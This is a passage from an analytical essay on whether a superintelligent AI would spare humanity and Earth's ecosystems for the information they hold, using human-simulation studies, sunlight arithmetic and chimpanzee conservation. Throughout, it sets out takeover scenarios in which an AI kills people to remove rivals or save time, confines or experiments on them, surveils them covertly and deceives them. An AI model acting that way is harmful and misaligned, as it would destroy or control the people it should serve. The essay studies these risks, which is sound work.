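Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives. They gave a language model each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as the interviewee would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model gave the same answer as the interviewee 69 per cent of the time. When the interviewees answered again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81 per cent of the time, so the model was 85 per cent as accurate as they were.

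Much of that accuracy comes from knowing what people in general tend to say. A later version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports a score of 74 per cent for a model given only demographic facts, and 86 per cent for one given both interviews and survey answers.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared such models with a rule that ignores the individual and always guesses the average answer to each question. The rule was more accurate in all four data sets. In one of these, over 2,000 people had answered more than 500 questions each. The rule scored 75.6 out of 100, a language model with a description of each person scored 72.7, and the people's own earlier answers scored 81.6.

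They then looked only at how each person differed from the average. About 61 per cent of this variation was stable when the same people answered the same questions again, and the rest was noise. The language model accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation, while an ordinary statistical model that also learned from other people's answers to the same question accounted for 15 per cent using the same personal records. A superintelligence could presumably do better than both, but nobody knows how much of the remaining 46 per cent of stable variation could be predicted from the records. Because these differences are stable, the AI could also learn much about them by asking people once and keeping the answers. It would still need the people for questions it had not yet thought of.

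The simulations also tend to exaggerate experimental effects. Park and colleagues ran five psychology experiments on both the people and their simulations. The same four experiments produced clear effects in both groups, but the simulated effects were 1.3 to 9 times as large. One likely reason is that simulated people are too alike. The usual measure of effect size divides an effect by how much individuals vary, so less variation makes the result larger. Ahn and colleagues found that simulated answers varied less than real ones in three of their four data sets.

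A more direct test is whether simulated people could replace some of the real ones in an experiment. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed twelve such experiments in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* If simulated answers correlate at $\rho$ with the real differences between people in the same condition, even an unlimited number of them can replace at most a share $\rho^2$ of the participants. Replacing 10 per cent therefore requires a correlation of about 0.32. The highest correlation was 0.26. The median was 0.028, which would replace fewer than one participant in a thousand.

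Newer models were not reliably better at this. A second study was chosen to suit the models because its answers depended heavily on people's political party. In that study, the correlation rose from 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.22 for GPT-5.4, but fell slightly from an older version of Qwen, a Chinese model, to a newer one.

### Models left to run on their own

If people were gone, an AI could learn what they would have done only from a simulation that could run for years without them. Predicting a real person's next choice is much easier. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model of the same name to imitate participants in 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. With new participants, the model typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent. The figure was 56 per cent for the same model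 without this training and 57 per cent for psychologists' specialised models.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why good predictions can be misleading. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two options. One pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20, and after 50 choices they swap. People soon notice and change over. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right nearly every time, except when the person changes over. But if the model makes the choices itself, it will pick the same option for ever.

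When Centaur made all the choices in this task, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The untrained language model behaved more like the reference, which in this case was a standard mathematical model of learning and not a group of people. In a card-sorting test that it had not been trained on, Centaur also made far more errors than people did.

The two teams disagree about Centaur's behavior on a task they both used, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, running by itself, earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues report that it did not explore more when it had more choices left. Both results could be correct, because the teams measured different things. That would be a reason for caution, since a simulation can match people on the measure its makers chose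 and still differ from them on another.

Other researchers have concentrated on size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the growth of simulated societies from a town of 25 characters to a million, and *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) goes further. But the survey notes that the characters in the town lost coherence within hours of simulated time unless they could look up their memories and reflect on them. If simulated people are poor imitations, running a billion of them would not remove the mistakes they share. Park's team says in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* that current designs need more work before anyone can rely on them.

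### Checking a simulation against its original

A simulation can have errors that studying its output would not reveal. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes that AI should simulate participants to develop theories of how people think, but says that researchers must keep checking any such simulator against human data it was not trained on. A superintelligence would therefore have a reason to keep the people and ecosystems it simulates, even when the simulation is good.

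Old data can help simulate people, but they are a poor guide to new questions. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on 170 studies. It accounted for 7.6 per cent of the differences between individuals in those studies but only 0.7 per cent in 40 others, where an ordinary language model without that training accounted for 1.8 per cent. Testing the model only on familiar studies would have made it seem much better than it was.

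Wang and colleagues measured how quickly real answers correct a simulation. They used a survey in which American Democrats and Republicans overestimated each other's hostility by 24 to 38 points. They calculated each model's average error on a sample of real people and subtracted it from the model's predictions for a second group. The table shows how many points the corrected predictions still differed from the survey's results.

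| Real people checked | GPT-5.4 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 39.9 |
| 25 | 14.5 | 31.8 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 29.8 |
| 500 | 3.7 | 29.5 |

For GPT-5.4, quadrupling the number of people roughly halves the error, as in an opinion poll. The squared error is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people, so adding one more person reduces it by an amount roughly proportional to $1/n^2$. The ten-thousandth person therefore reduces the squared error by only about a ten-thousandth as much as the hundredth. Meta's Llama 4 Scout stopped improving almost immediately because this correction couldn't fix whatever was wrong with the model. An AI relying on such a model would have to improve it before adding more people would help.

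If people never changed, the value of checking the simulation against them would fall towards zero. But suppose the true average answer to some question drifts away from the simulation by about 1 point a year in a random direction, and individuals differ from the average by about 20 points. After a century without checks, the simulation would typically be wrong by 10 points. Asking 400 people every year would keep the error to about 1 point. The AI would want to keep asking for as long as it cared about the answer, but it would need only 400 people, or one in 20 million.

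This arithmetic treats people as separate sources of information. An AI couldn't check a simulated financial crash or the simulated spread of a new religion against a village of 400 people, because these things happen only in large societies. To test a simulation of eight billion people living together, it might need close to that many real people living together, and each run of history would give it only one result to compare.

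The same is true of ecosystems, where the effect of keeping only a sample is easier to measure. Ecologists have studied patches of rainforest near Manaus, Brazil, since ranchers cleared the land around them. In 2003 Gonçalo Ferraz and colleagues estimated that a 100-hectare patch loses half its understorey bird species in less than 15 years, and that slowing the loss tenfold requires a patch a thousand times larger. If an AI kept 100 hectares to check its simulated rainforest against, it would soon be comparing the simulation with a different kind of forest.

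## What it would cost to leave the Earth alone

Only a tiny share of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. On a sphere drawn around the Sun at our distance, $R$ = 150 million km, the Earth is a disc of radius $r$ = 6,370 km, so the share it intercepts is

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi R^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Optimists infer that a superintelligence with the rest of the sunlight to use would spare the Earth for even a slight benefit, and information could be that benefit. This gives a figure for Musk's remark about the minuscule gain in robots.

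Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that people don't give away even a small share of their wealth for nothing. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, has \$170 billion. The fraction of it that matches Earth's share of the Sun's light is \$77, but Arnault won't send you \$77 just because he can afford it. He might pay \$77 for a cookie, but only if he wanted it that much and couldn't get it cheaper elsewhere. Likewise, an AI wouldn't give up sunlight for our information if it could get that information from a substitute using fewer resources.

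Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Some people expect trade to protect us from a superintelligence for the same reason. Yudkowsky accepts the law but points out that it assumes both parties continue to exist. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Similarly, for trade to protect us, the Earth would have to give the AI more than the AI could produce with the same sunlight. Recent chips running on that sunlight could do as much computing as about 170 trillion human brains, using Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain.

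This reply is stronger for some goals than for others. A paper-clip maker might get proportionally more clips from every extra joule. But an AI whose goal was knowledge would already have over two billion times as much computing from the rest of the sunlight as it could get from the Earth's share. The 170 trillion brains that share would add might discover very little, and they couldn't deduce contingent facts about living things. Yudkowsky limits his argument to AIs with no interest in anything that lives here.

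### The size of the gap

The figure of one part in 2.2 billion assumes that the AI can use all the sunlight that misses the Earth. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a way to capture most of the Sun's output with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would be made from the planet Mercury and would orbit at about the planet's distance from the Sun.

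The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so a gap that let us see all of it would have to be about 860,000 km across at that distance. The gap would let through one part in 73,000 of the Sun's output, about 30,000 times as much light as the Earth receives. The collectors would orbit faster than the Earth, so they would keep crossing our view of the Sun. They could turn edge-on each time they did. If the AI left a permanent band open instead, about 0.7 per cent of the light would escape. A second layer of collectors further out could catch most of the light that missed us, so the AI could achieve the lower figure with some extra equipment.

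An AI might also want the Sun's matter. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. An AI that took the Sun apart could still light the Earth artificially. With perfect efficiency, this would take about 9 million tonnes of hydrogen a year. Over five billion years, that would add up to one part in 46 billion of the Sun's mass. The AI would also have to manage the Earth's orbit, which would widen as the Sun lost mass.

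If the AI wanted only people, it could use much less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone's bodies. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, although growing food would take more. Sparing the Earth would take relatively little energy, but keeping people some other way could take even less.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill us

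In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) gives three reasons for an AI that didn't care about humans at all to kill us: living things contain usable energy, a Dyson sphere would cut off our sunlight, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another.

Living things contain very little energy compared with what the Sun emits. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that all life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning it would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun emits in about 55 millionths of a second. But Soares replies that the AI doesn't have to choose between sunlight and the biosphere. If burning the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to gather the fuel, an indifferent AI can gain by using both.

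He expects the Earth to freeze once a Dyson sphere surrounds the Sun. Whether it would freeze depends on where the AI uses the energy, because the collectors eventually turn it into heat. If they radiated the heat evenly from Mercury's distance, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared, which plants can't use to grow, so most life would still die.

Soares compares us with horses too. The horses that remain are mostly there because people like them. He thinks an AI would stop trading with us once it could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner. In the discussion below his post, he agrees that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, which he counts as death. Such an AI would value information about people but wouldn't need to keep them alive.

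### Very small reasons

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that a very small reason can outweigh a very small loss of resources. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about \$100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. He thinks an AI with messy preferences could easily care about us that much. But it could also slightly dislike us, or want the Earth in particular for a giant data centre.

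Another researcher, Carl Shulman, agreed with nearly all of this and added that humans might be useful for trade and science. That makes information one of the small reasons, but it differs from kindness because a good enough brain scan might satisfy an AI that wants only what people know, while no scan would satisfy one that wants the people who exist to go on living.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised similar points on the forum LessWrong, where its title is *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. Arnault has given roughly \$100 million to charity, but a critic answered that this doesn't mean he would give \$77 to you, since many other people have as good a claim. Another commenter said that caring a little may not be enough, because an AI willing to give up \$1 for our survival won't save us if survival costs \$2. One reply to *The Sun is big* adds that even an AI with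 some concern for people could run uploads (copies of their minds on computers) far more efficiently than it could save the physical Earth.

The objection about competing claims is weaker for information than for charity. Arnault could find many people in need, but Earth is the only planet known to have life.

### The cost of an early delay

An AI that wanted to spread through the universe would lose more from delay than from sparing the Earth's sunlight, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), he estimates that at least 10²¹ stars are still within reach. At that rate, a year's delay would lose about 200 billion stars, roughly as many as the Milky Way contains, and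 a second's delay would lose about 6,000.

Sparing the Earth could delay the AI because its first factories, power stations and raw materials would be here. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI down by about a month rather than a year. A month's delay would reduce what it could reach by one part in 60 billion.

The delay would be shorter if the AI expanded from Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg start with a single square kilometre of solar panels there. Machines use the power to mine the planet and make more collectors, which power more mining. Each batch of material takes five years to process and put in orbit, but the swarm grows so fast that Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days. That is about 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average. If the doubling time is $D$, starting with $k$ times as much equipment saves roughly

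$$D\log_2 k.$$

Starting with 1,000 square kilometres instead of one would save about 5.7 years. But people have already built more than 10,000 square kilometres of solar panels, so the AI could make that many without destroying the biosphere. The time saved by ruining the Earth therefore depends on how much more the AI could send by doing so. If it could send four times as much, it would save two doublings, or 14 months, worth about one part in 4.4 billion. Faster machines would reduce that further, since the saving is proportional to $D$.

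An AI competing with others would have more reason to hurry. At this growth rate, a rival with a week's lead would be about 2 per cent larger, which might decide a war. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI that would have spared the Earth in peacetime might kill us during a war to avoid a delay of a few days.

### Waste heat

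Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are more likely to wreck our climate than a Dyson sphere. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI doubled energy use every year with fusion power, the extra heat alone would warm the planet by about 5 °C after nine years and 35 °C after twelve. These figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would add to the warming. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the Earth already absorbs most of the energy they collect.

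The AI could avoid most of this by moving its growth off Earth early. If energy use on Earth stopped growing at 60 times its present level, waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.6 °C before feedbacks, and the AI would still have far more power than it needed to start work on Mercury.

Mercury would also have a heat problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticises Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, whose figures do imply extreme temperatures. The plan assumes that only a tenth of the energy lifts material into space, and most of the mining happens in the last four years. If most of the rest of the energy became heat on Mercury during those years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 °C to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. To avoid this, the machines would have to work more slowly or waste much less energy.

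The mirrors could also use less material. Armstrong and Sandberg allow enough metal for mirrors half a millimetre thick, but think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick is more likely. Iron film that thin would require only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, or a seventh of the asteroid belt's, not counting struts and machinery. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth takes about seven times as much energy as lifting it off Mercury, and asteroids have so little gravity that lifting material off them takes very little energy, so an AI looking for bulk material has good reason to start elsewhere than the Earth.

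### The danger of a rival

Expanding from Mercury does less to solve Soares's third problem, that humans might build a second superintelligence. It could increase the danger at first, because people would still have their laboratories while most of the AI's machines were elsewhere. Soares thinks killing us would be easier for the AI than watching everyone forever. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of losing half its future to a rival, the AI's expected loss would be about 1,100 times as large as the loss from giving up the Earth's share of sunlight.

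Shulman replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person for much less than a trillionth of its resources. If each guard needed as much computing as a human brain, ten guards per person would use about 82 terawatts on recent chips, or one part in 2,100 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The guards might need more computing than that, but the AI would have plenty. Once the swarm was complete, a rival limited to the Earth's sunlight would have only one part in 2.2 billion of the AI's power. The risk is therefore greatest early on, when the AI has the fewest resources for guards.

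Another commenter on Soares's post suggested that destroying our technology would be easier than killing everyone. The species would survive, though most people probably would not, and the modern societies that an AI might have wanted to study would end.

### What the low price buys

The earlier test compares what the AI gives up by keeping the original with the extra information the original supplies. Suppose that everything the AI could learn from the living world is worth a millionth of all it could otherwise achieve, or 1,000 parts per billion, and that the best substitute uses almost no resources. The table shows what the AI does if sparing the Earth means giving up 1 part per billion, and if the risk of a rival raises that to 500.

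| Share of the value a substitute captures | Value only the original supplies (parts per billion) | Cost of 1 | Cost of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Keep | Keep |
| 90% | 100 | Keep | Replace |
| 99% | 10 | Keep | Replace |
| 99.95% | 0.5 | Replace | Replace |
| All | 0 | Replace | Replace |

If the AI gives up only the smaller amount by leaving the Earth alone, a substitute has to capture more than 99.9 per cent of the value before the AI prefers it. The threshold was only 72 per cent in the example with frozen samples, where the land was worth much more to the AI. If guards and factories on other planets keep that amount small, even a rather good record might not be enough.

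An even smaller benefit could be enough if the AI plans far ahead. If it plans to exist for another million years and uses only our Sun, a permanent improvement of one part in two million billion would make up for leaving the Earth its sunlight for a year. A single useful surprise from a rainforest could easily matter that much, but the AI must expect to learn it from the living forest and not from its samples, its simulations or its own research.

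## In what condition people and ecosystems would be kept

An AI that found living people and ecosystems more valuable than any substitute would still have to decide how many to keep and how they should live. Musk expects such an AI to want to see humanity grow and prosper. But an AI interested only in information would choose the arrangement that supplied the most information for the resources used, and the people in it might be miserable. Mowshowitz doubts that leaving humans alone to see what happens would be the best way to get interesting results out of the universe.

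### Fruit flies and chickens

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them.

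Ordinary experimental design shows why an AI might want a large control group. If it compares $n_1$ happy people with $n_2$ unhappy ones, and people within each group typically vary by $\sigma$, the error variance of the measured difference is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right).$$

If an AI were comparing happy and unhappy people in a group of 1,000, the error variance would be smallest with 500 of each. With only ten unhappy people, it would be about 25 times as large. An AI that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to accept that loss of precision, but if 1,000 people were enough, it would also have no reason to use all of humanity.

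Alexander also doubts that an AI's interest in happy people would last. Scientists have occasionally set up colonies of very happy rats, he says, and then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. After a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting. He predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, run simulations until it understood the general principles of intelligent life, and move on. This assumes scans are good enough, but the control group and the tanks remain possible even if they aren't.

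Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that cares about symmetry. Humans look symmetrical and make a lot of wheels, but the AI could get more symmetry by rearranging our atoms into more symmetrical objects, or by building factories that make such objects more efficiently. Even if its idea of symmetry required humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the clones wherever they took up the least space.

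Yudkowsky and Soares's real example is chickens. Nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs, so businesses that mainly cared about eggs kept hens in terrible conditions. Farmers also bred chickens for meat, and some of these chickens now have breasts so large that they can't walk. Cattle farmers don't let their animals choose their mates. Yudkowsky and Soares note that pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, because wanting only eggs gives nobody a reason to treat the hens well.

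Alexander suggests that an AI curious only about things that already exist might also forbid people to have children, because children would complicate the world without interesting the AI.

Both arguments depend on the same step, which is that the conditions that yield the most of a product are rarely the best ones for whoever produces it. Let $x$ stand for people's living conditions, $I(x)$ for the value of the information they supply, and $C(x)$ for what the AI gives up to provide those conditions. The AI chooses $x$ to maximise

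$$I(x) - C(x).$$

If a superintelligence kept people for their information, their happiness would affect how it kept them only if it changed how much information they supplied or how many resources they used. Even then, the effect might be too small to matter. Suppose a caged hen with a tenth of a square metre lays 280 eggs a year and a hen with a whole square metre lays 300. Cages still yield 2,800 eggs per square metre instead of 300, so a farmer short of space will choose cages.

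A second copy of a fact adds nothing, whereas a farm's thousandth egg is as useful as its first. An AI seeking information would therefore gain little from cloning its most informative human or crowding as many people as possible into a small space. It would do better with fewer people who differed more. This makes it less likely that people would be kept as if on a factory farm, but it gives the AI a reason to reduce our numbers. The differences it wanted might also include those between rich and poor or healthy and sick.

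### What disturbance destroys

Defenders of Musk's argument can reply that some information exists only in undisturbed systems. In 1947 Rudolf Schenkel described wolves in a Swiss zoo competing for rank, and his work helped spread the idea of the "alpha" wolf. David Mech, who spent years watching wild wolves in the Canadian Arctic, reported in 1999 that a typical wild pack is a family led by the parents. An AI that kept wolves only in enclosures would risk drawing false conclusions about how wolves live in the wild.

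Chimpanzees provide similar evidence. Wessling, Whiten and colleagues (2025), in *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*, report that biologists have identified more than 40 kinds of tool use that may be cultural, such as cracking nuts with stones, and warn that human pressure erodes this variety. In 2019 Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues compared 144 chimpanzee communities and found that the behaviours they studied were on average 88 per cent less likely to occur where human impact was greatest. Other differences between the places could explain part of that gap, but the finding suggests that animals can survive while much of what makes them informative disappears.

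People also change their behaviour when they know that someone is watching. Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell suddenly in June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. The government had been collecting it for years, but visits fell when people found out. An AI that wanted to observe natural behaviour could therefore watch everyone all the time, as long as nobody knew. The argument from disturbance gives the AI a reason to avoid visible interference, but no reason to respect people's privacy, and it also gives the AI a reason to deceive them.

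An AI might also be able to restore the missing part of natural life without restoring freedom. In 2016 Lalit Beura and colleagues found that laboratory mice, which live in unusually clean conditions, have immune systems resembling those of newborn babies. Stephan Rosshart and colleagues then bred mice that had laboratory genes and the microbes of wild mice but still lived in cages. In 2019 they reported that these mice reacted to a drug much as human volunteers had in a disastrous 2006 trial, a reaction that tests in ordinary laboratory mice had not predicted.

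Captivity can increase the supply of new behaviour. In 2013 Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave captive and wild spotted hyenas the same puzzle box with meat inside. The captive hyenas opened it far more often and tried more ways of opening it. They may have been less afraid of a strange metal object, or had more energy.

Some research seems to require giving its subjects some freedom. The Scientist's *Chimps semi-retired* describes chimpanzees leaving laboratories for sanctuaries as excellent subjects for behavioural research, because they would be free to roam and socialise. They would still be confined to the sanctuary, however.

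Leaving a population undisturbed doesn't make it healthy or safe. Jane Goodall began watching the chimpanzees at Gombe in 1960. eTurboNews' *Tanzania’s Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall’s Era* reports that their number has since fallen from about 150 to about 77. Disease has caused more than half of the recorded deaths, and fights between communities about a fifth. An AI that wanted to observe an undisturbed humanity would have to let our wars and epidemics continue, even those it could easily stop.

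### Whether new ideas require freedom

An AI that wanted new ideas would have a better reason to treat people well. In 2019 Alex Bell and colleagues found that American children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. They estimated that the country would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and poorer children invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. An AI that wanted inventions from people would therefore want to educate them and reduce poverty.

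Political freedom seems less essential, at least in science. Patel pointed out to Musk that physicists made discoveries under the Soviet and Nazi governments. Musk answered that people who can't escape a system will do physics within it, which suggests that an AI could get physics from people it had trapped. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led the design of a successful Soviet bomber while a prisoner. Novels and political ideas probably suffer more under such control, and an AI that could do its own physics might value them more than physics done by people.

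Population size also affects how many ideas a society produces and keeps. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the tools that ten Pacific island societies used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only 5.5 times as many types. If the number of types grows as a power of population, the exponent for these two societies is about 0.3, so a population ten times as large would have only about twice as many types.

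If that relationship held for humanity's ideas in general, an AI that kept one person in a thousand would keep about an eighth of the variety. That is a very large extrapolation from a comparison of fishing tools. Mark Collard and colleagues found no effect of population size among hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits depended more on the risk of running short of food. Still, the Pacific figures show how the argument for large numbers could be right even if most people were unnecessary.

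Contact between groups also matters, and more contact is not always better. In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had small groups of people solve a problem on computers. Groups whose members could see only some of the others' work explored more varied solutions and made more progress than groups whose members could see everything. An AI that wanted variety might therefore stop people from travelling or talking to one another. Educating people and keeping many of them alive could help it get new ideas, but so could some restrictions that people would resent.

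### How many people would be enough

Statistics gives a rough idea of the smallest useful population. If an AI asks $n$ randomly chosen people a yes-or-no question, the typical error in the share who say yes is at most

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

The usual margin of error, which should contain the true answer 95 per cent of the time, is about twice that.

Finding a rare idea or ability takes a large sample of people. If a share $p$ of people have it, a random sample of $n$ people includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance, the sample needs about $3/p$ people.

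| People observed | Margin of error | Chance of including a one-in-a-million person |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 2 points | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 points | 63% |
| 3 million | 0.06 points | 95% |
| 8.2 billion | 0.001 points | almost 100% |

A sample of a few thousand people is enough to answer most questions about averages, and few decisions depend on the difference between 0.06 and 0.001 points. An AI that wanted separate answers for speakers of each of the world's 7,000 or so languages would need about 17 million people, or 0.2 per cent of those now alive. It would need 300 million to be fairly sure of including someone with an idea that only one person in 100 million has.

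A patient AI could see as many individuals by keeping a small population for a long time as by keeping a large one briefly. At the present rate, three million children are born in just over a week. A population of 10,000 people who each lived 80 years would have about 125 births a year and would take 24,000 years to produce three million. The same trade-off applies to rare social events. If something happens once a century in a typical country, an AI watching 200 countries will see about two cases a year, while an AI watching one country will wait a century on average for each.

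Small populations also lose genetic variation by chance, at about $1/(2N)$ per generation, where $N$ is the number of people who effectively contribute to the next generation. With 500 such people, a population would lose nearly two thirds of its variation in 1,000 generations unless the AI added some back from frozen cells. The AI also couldn't learn how a society of billions behaves by studying a small population.

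These figures suggest that information alone could justify keeping between a few thousand and a few hundred million people. An AI would need all eight billion of us only if it wanted to find people with extremely rare traits quickly, study a society of that size, or learn about every individual life.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

Chimpanzees, which Patel asked about, are a partial test because they have long lived alongside a more intelligent species interested in studying them. When Patel said that humans weren't expanding the chimpanzees' range, Musk replied that we have made protected zones for them and have chosen not to exterminate them. Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans. Musk answered that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, dropping the comparison. Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* reports that he used the same comparison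 as a warning in 2018, saying that humans had pushed other primates "into a very small habitat".

The decline in chimpanzee numbers fits the warning better. Wessling and colleagues report that Africa once had one to two million chimpanzees and now has fewer than 460,000. *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* gives separate estimates for the four subspecies, which add up to between 380,000 and 458,000. Wessling's team cites a prediction that the total will fall by more than half over the next 75 years. If humanity shrank in the same proportion as chimpanzees have so far, 1.9 to 3.8 billion people would be left.

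Protected areas cover only some chimpanzees. National protected areas contain 17 per cent of the range of the western chimpanzee, whose numbers fell by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*. In one part of Tanzania, about three quarters of the chimpanzees live outside the national park. *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem* estimates that numbers there are falling by 2.41 per cent a year, which would halve them in about 28 years.

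Research has protected some wild chimpanzees. In 2011 Geneviève Campbell and colleagues reported that primates were more common near a long-running research station in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire than elsewhere in the park, probably because poachers stayed away. But scientists can also bring disease. In 2008 Sophie Köndgen and colleagues showed that human respiratory viruses had killed chimpanzees at Taï. According to the Taipei Times (2019), field researchers said they had all seen their study groups become isolated and chimpanzees were ending up in "forest ghettos".

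*Primates in peril* describes an assessment of 120 areas in Africa, which found that law enforcement did the most to maintain great ape populations, followed by the long-term involvement of conservation groups. This doesn't show why people protect the apes, because a government may pay for guards out of moral concern or to attract tourists. But an interest in research hasn't been enough to stop the apes' decline.

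Laboratory chimpanzees are a closer match to the argument about information, because people bred them for the information they could supply. *Projected Extinction Year and Lifetime Maintenance Costs* (2025) traces their history. In 1986 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a breeding programme, mainly for HIV research, because chimpanzees were the only research primates that could catch the main type of the virus. Scientists later found a substitute, a hybrid virus that gives macaques AIDS. The NIH suspended breeding in 1995 and made the ban permanent in 2007.

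Francis Collins, then the director of the NIH, gave practical and moral reasons for using fewer chimpanzees. In Technology Networks' *NIH to Significantly Reduce the Use of Chimpanzees in Research*, he says that their likeness to humans made them uniquely valuable for some research but also meant that using them needed greater justification. When he retired the last 50 in 2015, he told Nature that the need for research had "essentially shrunk to zero", as Scientific American's *NIH to Retire All Research Chimpanzees* reports. The NIH had received only one application to use them in two years, and the applicant later withdrew it. In the same decision, Collins said that research on other primates would continue. The NIH therefore acted on moral concern for chimpanzees when scientists hardly needed them any more, and macaques, the substitute, remained in use.

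Concern for research chimpanzees has improved the lives of the survivors. Under a 2000 law, the US government pays for their lifetime care. Michigan Public's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven* (2025) describes two males in their fifties, Al and Kamaka, who joined a group with four females at a sanctuary in Louisiana. As far as the sanctuary's director knew, neither had lived with females in captivity before. Caring for the 319 chimpanzees that the NIH owned or supported in 2023 should cost about \$148 million before inflation, or more than \$460,000 each. None of them is supposed to breed, and the last will probably die in 2062.

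People an AI kept for information might meet a similar end. While it needed them, it would decide where they lived and whether they had children. Once it found a substitute, it would have no further use for them, and would provide a comfortable retirement only if it cared about them. Humans are a poor model of a single AI in one respect, since they disagree about chimpanzees and often fail to enforce their own laws. An AI could protect us much better than that, but only if it wanted to.

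### Simulated people who might suffer

Simulation could spare living people from an AI's experiments, but the simulated people might suffer instead. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI that creates perhaps trillions of conscious simulated people to learn about human psychology. It exposes them to different situations, studies their reactions, and destroys them when it can learn nothing more from them.

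Nobody knows whether simulated people would be conscious. Many philosophers think the right computation would produce consciousness on any hardware. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, think an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran. Alexander says he doesn't know the answer and that a purely curious AI wouldn't care.

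Even a small chance that such simulations are conscious matters if an AI runs enough of them. If the chance is 1 per cent and the AI runs a trillion simulated lives, the expected number of conscious lives is 10 billion, more than the number of people now alive. The actual number would be either zero or a trillion, and the AI could have run all of them before anyone found out which.

Crude simulations are less worrying. A model that represents a person only as a list of survey answers presumably feels nothing, and Alexander thinks an AI might prefer such models if they used fewer resources. But crude models leave out more of what an AI might want to learn. A simulation detailed enough to replace a living person would be more likely to reproduce whatever makes them conscious.

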